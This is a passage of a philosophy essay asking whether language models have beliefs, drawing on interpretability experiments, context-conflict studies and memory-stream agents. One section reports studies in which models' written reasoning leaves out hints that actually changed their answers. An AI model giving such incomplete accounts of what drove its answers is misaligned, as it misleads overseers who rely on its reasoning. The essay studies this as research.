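The 1990 argument also requires its networks to be theories of human cognition that compete with symbolic ones, but current language models are engineering products. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) concedes that understanding human cognition may not be the main aim of deep learning research, though psychologists and neuroscientists do use its methods to build better models. Millière and Buckner add that language models learn from far more words than any child hears. Findings about how language models such as Claude store facts are therefore poor evidence about how people remember them.

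Subotić (2021), in *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma*, had already defended the 1990 argument using networks from engineering called LSTMs, which have memory cells and gates that control what information the cells add, output and discard. One generated dialogue for tasks such as finding a hotel, and people judged its replies more informative and natural than those of rival systems. Another classified people's mental states from recordings of their brain waves with 97.5% accuracy. Subotić observes that neither model's description mentions beliefs or desires, and concludes that connectionist cognitive science can do without them, although historians may still find it useful to say, for example, that Cato wanted to destroy Carthage.

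This is weak evidence against belief. The brain-wave network was designed to detect people's mental states, not to have any itself. A description of a network's wiring would probably not mention beliefs even if the network had some. Subotić also argues that having so many layers and so much training data makes it impossible to pick out one stored item in a network as the causally active one. This is closer to the central claim of the 1990 argument, and experiments on transformers can test it.

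If transformers are not theories of human memory, the argument doesn't bear on whether people have beliefs. But we can still apply it to the models themselves. If a transformer has no separate states for the propositions it has stored, it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. A critic of the original argument can start from the premise that people have beliefs and conclude that the connectionist model of human memory is wrong. That reply is harder to make here, because nobody can conclude that Claude is not a transformer. Many people also already doubt that language models have beliefs, so they would not find the conclusion absurd.

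### Replacing Texas with California

In the best-known experiment on a model's intermediate steps, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has only learned to associate Dallas with Austin. They built a more interpretable copy of the model, with 30 million features, and found groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". In the original model, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it produce words that were not capitals.

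The researchers found the features for California using a similar sentence about Oakland. In the most striking test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the sentence about Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a related swap between two prompts, one asking for the capital of the country a city is in and the other for the telephone code of the country a university is in. When researchers copied the activity for the Swiss university EPFL from the second prompt into the first, the model favoured "Bern", answering the first prompt's question for the second prompt's country. So at least some of these intermediate states can be used in more than one line of inference.

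These states behave much as Egan suggested occurrent beliefs might. The model stores the location of Dallas in its weights, the sentence about Dallas produces an active state for Texas, and that state helps cause the answer. However, the features stand for Texas, not for the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a direct association between Dallas and Austin contributed alongside the two steps. They say that their method gives a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the sentences they have tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

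Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran a larger test with better controls. Shi trained models on changed facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could then state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required using it, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. With their original facts, the same models had correctly answered slightly more than half of such questions.

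Shi then replaced the activity at the words that describe the person's country with the activity that the original model has when it reads "This is about Japan". On a fill-in version of 213 questions, this raised the accuracy of the retrained Qwen2.5 models from between 21% and 28% to about 54%, with smaller gains in two other model families. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. These controls show that the improvement came from the right intermediate fact and not merely from disturbing the activity.

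This is good evidence that one intermediate state can have its own effects, but it also makes it harder to call the stored fact a belief. If a person said that her friend was a Japanese citizen but always reasoned as if he were still French, she would seem to be reciting something she didn't believe.

Shi's results also bear on whether a model can gain one fact at a time. After ordinary training on the changed facts, Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously got right about other people or things in the same relation, and 83% of those about unrelated facts. A method that trained the model to represent the new country as it represents Japan when reading about it raised these figures to 66% and 92%, and raised accuracy on two-step questions to 71%. Even then, the model lost about a third of the facts in the same relation, whereas Henry can learn where his keys are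 without a comparable loss.

It is also unclear how closely a model's reasoning steps follow a set order. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports an orderly sequence in models trained on questions of up to four steps, with deeper layers handling the later steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that a model can start recalling a later step early on. This early recall works rather like an intuition about the answer, and it influences weaker models more. An answer that draws on both the intuition and the orderly sequence would not come from a single chain of reasons.

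### Reserve routes

Transformers often have something like Clouseau's reserve belief. When researchers disable the components that normally produce an answer, others that had little effect before may take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding these backups by removing the main components and seeing which others become important. It concludes that the causes of a model's answer can't be identified from the intact model alone, because they reorganise when something is removed.

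Some parallel routes work differently. When a question concerns a particular year, such as which team an athlete played for that year, information about the year can reach the answer through the athlete's name or go directly to the end of the sentence. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that weakening the route through the name did not strengthen the direct route, and that the contributions of the two routes added up. Their shares varied with the kind of fact. In such a case we can say that both routes contributed, and roughly how much.

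*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects this research to the philosophy of causation. A backup that takes over when another component is disabled is like Bill, who is ready to burn down the barn if Ann fails to. If both had lit fires, each enough to burn it down, the barn would still have burned without either one. A researcher who removed one fire at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Researchers usually disable one component at a time, so they probably miss many causes. Backups are easier to find, because a researcher can disable a known component and see what replaces it. When two causes are both active, she may have to test many combinations to find them.

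Several stored facts can also be active when a model uses only one of them to produce the next word. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that models asked to list several correct answers to a question first promote all of them and then suppress the ones they have already given. An experimenter who found a state for the hotel would therefore still have to check whether it had affected the answer.

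### An experiment on two reasons for one conclusion

These studies concern several routes to one fact, or several answers to one question. But Clouseau has two unrelated facts that support the same conclusion. To test a case like his, we could tell a model that a man claims to have photographed the Eiffel Tower in London in 1850, and ask whether this could be true. The tower is in Paris and wasn't finished until 1889, and either fact is enough to answer "no". We would require a one-word answer so that the model couldn't write out its reasons first.

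The experimenter would first use claims that mention only the place or only the date to find the model's intermediate states for "Paris" and "1889". Then, in the full claim, she would replace the state for "Paris" with one for "London", taken from a sentence about Big Ben. She would keep the date's state as it was in the original run, so that an inactive reserve stayed inactive. Next she would replace the date with one before 1850 while keeping the place fixed, and finally she would replace both. The pattern of answers would show how the model had reached its "no".

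| What produced the original "no" | Change the place | Change the date | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place alone | yes | no | yes |
| The date alone | no | yes | yes |
| Both, either being enough | no | no | yes |
| Both, neither being enough | yes | yes | yes |

Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should keep the answer "no" in every case, since the man would still have been in the wrong city. Replacing the state for "Paris" with one from a different sentence about Paris should also leave the answer unchanged. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this kind of test for two-step questions.

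No published experiment appears to have used this design. The Dallas study is probably the closest, since a two-step route and a direct association both favoured "Austin". But both are ways of getting from Dallas to its state capital, so they aren't independent reasons.

Individual efficacy is compatible with any of the four patterns in the table, because we could tell from each one what the model used. It would be in doubt if the pattern changed with arbitrary details, such as which sentence about Big Ben supplied the replacement. If the last two patterns occurred almost every time, models would differ from people as common sense describes them, since we think people often act on only one of their reasons.

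Even a clear result would tell us only about active states. To connect it to what the model has stored, the experimenter would have to remove the tower's location from the weights and see whether the same answers changed. If models store separate copies of a fact for different kinds of question, she might have to remove several of them.

### Whether such states would be beliefs

Much like Egan, Chalmers locates a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its lasting ones in its weights. He proposes a programme called thought logging, which would produce a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. An extended version would also log reasons by linking an attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it.

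Chalmers says that a network can have propositional attitudes even if it is not built around them, and refers readers to the 1990 paper for the opposing view. He can say this partly because he accepts "generalized" attitudes, which need not meet every condition that common sense places on belief. Even a thermostat can have a goal in this sense. He can therefore log a system's attitudes without assuming propositional modularity. To log its reasons, he must still assume individual efficacy, because there would be no link to record if there were no fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

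Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious about belief. They and others use theories of representation on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and the system uses that information to guide what it does. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have such states. Goldstein and Levinstein find it debatable whether these states are beliefs that combine with desires to produce action, because a model's answers change so much with the wording of the question. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence unclear on whether models use the states that seem to track truth.

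Elhelo and colleagues' findings suggest one reason for this instability. If different kinds of questions draw on different stored copies of a fact, a model may give inconsistent answers because it has no single state for that fact, rather than because something interferes with a belief it has.

Propositional modularity plays little part in the current debate. Millière and Buckner describe positions ranging from eliminativism to realism, but the standard sceptical argument they report is that ascribing attitudes to language models is anthropomorphic. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein offer one of the more exact proposals, on which a belief-like state should be accurate, cohere with others, work the same way across topics, and guide the model's output. None of these conditions requires a separate part of the weights for each belief. The last does require something like individual efficacy, the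 requirement that the stories about Alice and Clouseau support best.

At the realist end, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we can attribute beliefs to a language model without examining its internals. They point out that we reliably and literally say that a model answered our question, and they argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions. An advantage of this argument is that discoveries about weights could not easily refute it. But when we say that a person answered "no" because of the date, we normally mean that the date made a difference in her thinking, and it is hard to see how we could mean that about a model without caring what happens inside it.

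Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, though they don't think we need to decide whether models have mental states. They argue that current methods for studying models' internals are too coarse to identify beliefs. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and her acceptance would guide what she says and fit with her other statements much as a belief would. We can tell the two apart by varying the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend studying how models behave across many kinds of conversation, with different tools, prompts and training, before interpreting their internals.

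They are right that an internal state counts as a belief about the Eiffel Tower only if it functions as one in many different situations. Shi's models stated their new facts almost perfectly but then failed to reason with them, which shows how badly a single kind of question can mislead. But behaviour is also limited as evidence when two reasons support the same answer. The model would tell the man with the photograph "no" whether it relied on the place or the date, and further conversation would show mainly that it has stored both facts.

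## Prompts, retrieved notes and written reasoning as belief stores in language models

A language model's answers depend on the text in its context window as well as on its weights. If someone types "Henry's car keys are in the refrigerator" and later asks where the keys are, the model can answer correctly, even though its training text never mentioned Henry. This resembles symbolic models that kept beliefs as sentence-like strings and copied some of them into a small working memory, except that here the strings are ordinary English.

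Such a system can hold sentences in its context, in files outside the model, and in the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer.

| Store | How an item gets in | How we delete it | How the system finds it | How it affects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A user or a program adds text | Remove the text and run the model again | By attention | Through the model's activity at later tokens |
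| Outside notes | A program saves a sentence to a file | Erase the entry | A search selects it and copies it into the context | Only once it is in the context |
| Written reasoning | The model writes it, one token at a time | Edit the text and let the model continue | By attention | As context for everything the model writes next |

Anyone can read the sentences in prompts, retrieved notes and written reasoning, so they are much easier to interpret than weights. It is harder to tell whether they are functionally discrete and whether each has its own effects.

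### Many patterns at once

Network A has at most one activation pattern at a time, which was one reason why Ramsey and colleagues denied that such patterns could be beliefs. A transformer's context is different. In each layer, the model computes two further vectors for every token, one that works like a label and one that carries content, which engineers call the token's *value*. It normally keeps both for as long as the text stays in the context. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with all the labels and gives more weight to the values whose labels match better. If *v*₁ is the value for the first token and α₁ its weight, attention contributes

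α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …

where the weights add up to 1.

The sentence "Kangaroos are marsupials" can therefore stay in the context through a long conversation about trains, and its tokens keep their own values. These values are activation patterns, but they last, and thousands of them coexist. Chalmers places a network's active attitudes in its activations and its lasting ones in its weights. The tokens' values don't fit that division, because they are activations that can go unused.

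The four-weight memory described earlier added its hotel and train traces together before it received any question. A transformer keeps the values separate and adds them up only when it processes a new token, so an experimenter can see how much weight the hotel sentence received and remove its contribution without changing the other values.

Removing the hotel sentence has the side effect of increasing the attention given to the remaining text. Suppose attention gives 60% of its weight to the hotel sentence, 30% to the train sentence and 10% to everything else. If we remove the hotel sentence and change nothing else, the train sentence's share rises to 75%, because the weights must still add up to 1. The train sentence then behaves rather like Clouseau's reserve belief.

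Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, lists of facts about invented names and asked it questions that required following a chain of two to six facts. In one test, they altered a single fact by replacing the model's activity at the name that completed it with the activity for a different name. In 83% of cases, the model's final answer changed to the one that the altered fact implied. Millière and Buckner describe a related result from a transformer trained to trace variables through short programs. Its token positions came to work like memory addresses, and attention carried information between them in the same way whatever the variables were.

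So a fact in the context can be a discrete state with content and effects. However, each state belongs to a token, not a proposition, and the states of later tokens can include information from earlier ones. If the context continues "so the butler must be", the states at those words may already contain some of what the hotel sentence implied. Erasing only the hotel sentence's own values could leave that information in place. Deleting the sentence from the text and rerunning the model removes all of it, because the model then recomputes every later state.

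### Deleting Henry's note

Notes stored outside the model are even closer to the old symbolic memories. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, whose characters each combine a language model with a file of English sentences called a memory stream. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe how the stream works. A program records in it what the character observes. Because the stream soon grows long, the language model scores the entries for importance and picks out those relevant to the character's situation. The model also draws general conclusions and makes plans, which the program adds to the stream.

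Suppose Henry is a character of this kind and wonders where his car keys are. A search scores his notes for relevance and copies the two highest-scoring ones into the context.

| Henry's note | Relevance |
|---|---|
| The car keys are in the refrigerator. | 0.9 |
| The neighbour has a spare car key. | 0.7 |
| The car is in the garage. | 0.5 |

With all three notes in the file, the model receives the first two and can answer "in the refrigerator". If we erase the top note while Henry naps, the model instead receives the notes about the neighbour and the garage. Henry wakes up having forgotten where his keys are, but the other notes are intact. None of the experiments on weights described so far removes a single fact so cleanly.

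The deletion also brought the garage note into use. Similarly, adding new notes about the car could push the refrigerator note out of the top two, and Henry would fail to recall something that was still in his file. Both effects are consistent with common sense, because people who can't find their keys start to think about spare ones, and people often fail to recall things they know.

Duplicates matter more, because a belief can survive the loss of one note. If Henry made a plan that morning, his stream may also contain "At eight, take the car keys out of the refrigerator." If we erase only the observation, the plan remains and Henry still goes to the refrigerator. To remove the belief, we have to find every note that states or implies it. We can do this because the notes are separate, but entries do not correspond one-to-one with beliefs.

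An outside file also makes the answer clear in some versions of Clouseau's case. If his file contains notes about the hotel and the train, and the search retrieves only the hotel note, then the train note had no effect on his conclusion. We can establish this without examining the network. If the search retrieves both, we have to find out what the model did with the two notes in its context.

### When the text contradicts the weights

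A sentence in the context may conflict with what the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a certain film. Each question followed a sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

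When the models had already given their own answers earlier in the conversation, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The wrong sentence then conflicted with the model's earlier answer as well as with its weights. That was true for obscure and famous subjects alike, yet both models adopted the wrong answer about 95% of the time for the most obscure third of subjects, compared with about 71% for the most famous third. This difference probably came from the weights, since training text mentions famous subjects more often.

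Instructions made the biggest difference. Jeripity Venkata tested two of them on 100 of the questions. The first told the models to use only the document, and the second told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time. With the second, GPT-5.5 gave it in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, but Llama 4 Maverick gave it in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

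The same sentence was in the context under both instructions, so having a sentence in the context can't be the same as believing it. Giving the document's answer doesn't show belief either, since a pupil can answer exam questions about a passage without believing it.

Models also can't reliably keep the two sources separate. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) showed GPT-5.2 a passage but asked it to answer from its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and only 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for another answer. GPT-5.5 had been much better at ignoring Jeripity Venkata's documents, but those were single sentences, and a realistic passage may be harder to disregard. GPT-5.2's own knowledge also interfered when it had to rely only on the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower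 when the passage was implausible and contradicted what it had learned.

We therefore can't tell which source a model used from its instructions, or from its answer matching one of the sources.

### Whether written reasoning causes the answer

If Clouseau were a model that reasons in writing, he might write "The hotel is closed for the season, so the butler can't have slept there" and then "He is lying." The belief he used seems to be stated outright. Chalmers points out that written reasoning is already expressed as propositions, but that it is often an inaccurate record of the process that produced an answer and probably leaves a lot out.

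*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines a written step's direct causal role by deletion. A later step depends on an earlier one if removing only the earlier one changes what the model writes at the later point. This is Clark's counterfactual test applied to sentences, and it has the same problem when there are backups. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from other steps.

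von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine models partway through. They inserted false mathematical facts, for instance, or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and let the models continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". This doesn't show that the inserted text was idle. Some insertions more than tripled the length of the reasoning, so they had large effects on what the model wrote, even when the answer stayed the same.

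Models recover much less often when they have to answer straight away. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason about a passage, then replaced the passage with a version that supported a different answer. In one example, the two versions gave different birthplaces for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. When the models continued directly from their old reasoning, they repeated its conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases, even though the new passage was in their context.

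Deleting a premise from the context therefore does not necessarily remove a conclusion the model has already drawn from it. People are similar, and Clouseau might remain convinced that the butler lied long after forgetting his reasons for thinking so.

The old conclusion influenced answers much less when Li and colleagues put the same reasoning in a new request, before the passage. On one set of questions, the share of gpt-oss-20b's answers that followed the current passage rose from 24.0% to 78.0%. The order of the two texts accounted for most of this kind of change in two of the three models tested. When the reasoning and the passage agreed, the reasoning improved gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. We therefore can't use how much a stored item helps when it agrees with other text to predict how much it will influence answers when they conflict.

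Li and colleagues also found that, for two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of it. So the line "He is lying" may well cause Clouseau's answer, but we would still need to know whether the line about the hotel caused him to write it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested intermediate steps directly, using a model that wrote down each name it reached in the chain of facts. When they replaced the activity at one of these names with the activity for a different name, the final answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activity at random positions. Changing the written name itself worked in 88.2% of cases, so editing text somewhat overstates how much the activity at that step contributes. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate for replacing activity fell from 68.4% on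 two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones.

This is good evidence that a written step can affect an answer through its content, because the answer changed to a specific name that followed from the new step. But the facts were invented, so the model had no knowledge of them in its weights that it could use instead. Clouseau's memory contains a second sufficient reason for his conclusion, and a model that had read about both the hotel and the train might reach the same answer however we changed the line about the hotel.

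A model's answer doesn't always depend much on what its written reasoning means. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the logical validity of the reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct, and in which some models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. Such text may help cause an answer, but its effects don't depend on what it means in English, so it isn't semantically interpretable in the way belief requires.

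The sentence that most influences the answer may also differ from the one that states the reason. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 20 pieces of mathematical reasoning by one model with 14 billion weights. The researchers had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the answers. Sentences containing plans or second thoughts changed the answers more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. In Clouseau's case, "Let me check where he says he slept" might matter more than the sentence about the hotel, because after writing the first he would almost certainly write the second.

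Written reasoning can also omit a cause altogether. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that tested whether a model would go along with someone's suggestion, the rate across the models was 53.9%. These figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Even so, models clearly leave out some of what influences them. If Clouseau's written reasoning mentions only the hotel, we can't conclude that the train played no part.

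### Beliefs in English sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those in Smallville have beliefs according to most leading theories of belief. They think the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence with the right content in its memory stream. A desire would be a sentence there of the form "You desire that…". One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, then invited every resident of the town and asked what they would like to do at the party. On theories that identify beliefs and desires with dispositions to act, or with whatever best makes sense of behaviour, this is strong evidence that the agent has beliefs and desires.

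Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the agents also satisfy Fodor's more demanding theory, on which beliefs must be true or false, have causal powers, and largely conform to everyday generalisations about belief. The sentences in the memory stream are true or false, they affect what the agent does, and we can predict the agent's behaviour from them. They conclude that "their language of thought is English!" They allow that an agent without consciousness might be only a borderline believer on some theories, and that it might not count as a believer on theories based on human psychology.

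Since the sentences are also separate entries in a file, these agents seem to have the kind of belief that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A. This is surprising because a connectionist network does the agents' thinking.

A defender of the 1990 argument could reply that the sentences are separate only in the file. A sentence has no effect until a transformer processes it, using weights that store everything else the transformer has learned. The network may not even have a fixed part that processes the context. Researchers had identified some attention components that favour the context and others that favour trained knowledge, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these components switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

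That reply is weaker than it looks, because sentences read by the same system can still have separate effects. A judge reads two letters with the same brain, and we can still ask which one persuaded her. Semantic networks also need a program to search them, and nobody thinks this stops their nodes from having separate effects. But a sentence's effects are harder to predict when a distributed network reads it. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3 responded very differently to the same sentences. If storing a sentence were the same as having a belief, we would expect the sentence to have more uniform effects.

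A more serious problem is that an agent can store a sentence without believing it. A file might contain a false claim that a program copied from a website, or a line from a novel. The program could label some entries as beliefs, but the label would be more text, and it would work only if the model treated labelled entries differently. In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel applies a dispositional account of belief to robots. Whether a nursing robot believes the pills are in the second drawer would depend partly on whether it is disposed to look there, say so when asked, and draw the obvious conclusions. On this view, a note in the robot's file is not itself the belief, though it may help explain why the robot has it.

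The file also contains only a small part of what an agent seems to know. If we delete "Paris is the capital of France" from Henry's notes, he will still name the capital correctly, because the language model learned it in training. His notes probably don't mention that keys start cars or that refrigerators are cold. Without that background, the note about his keys would be as useless to him as Mrs T's last words about McKinley were to her. If Henry believes these background facts, the beliefs are in the weights, where the 1990 argument still has to be answered.

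Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also face a worry about fictional characters. A novelist might work out what a character would do from the character's beliefs and desires, much as the language model does in Smallville, but the character has no beliefs. They answer that a puppet has no mental states of its own if the explanation of everything it does includes the puppeteer's thoughts about what it is doing. This means that the novelist's character has no mental states, but it could also mean that the agents have none. If the language model has beliefs about what Henry would do next, Henry is its puppet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the language model as part of the agent, rather like its cerebral cortex, so they need a reason to count it as part of Henry rather than as his author.

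### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers had already argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a written note can be a belief. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up its address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers thought that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

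"The Extended Mind" counts information that a person can look up as a belief only under certain conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though the paper leaves open whether this is necessary. Henry's notes do well on the first two conditions if the search works. They do less well on trust, because a language model may follow or ignore the same sentence depending on its instructions. A program that saves every observation doesn't meet the past-acceptance condition, because it doesn't first decide whether each one is true.

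Otto and Henry differ in another way. Otto has many ordinary beliefs, including the belief that his notebook is reliable, and these are part of what makes it plausible to count its entries among his beliefs. It is still disputed whether a language model, the reader in this case, has any beliefs at all.

If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, his notebook is also a problem for the 1990 argument. Even if his brain stored everything as Network A does, the notebook would still contain separate, readable entries, and he could look up the museum without looking up the station. Some beliefs would therefore exist even if the argument were right about human memory. Ramsey and colleagues could answer that an entry counts as a belief only because Otto trusts it, and that trusting it means believing that it is accurate. If he has no beliefs in his head, he can't trust the notebook in that sense,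 so its entries aren't beliefs either.
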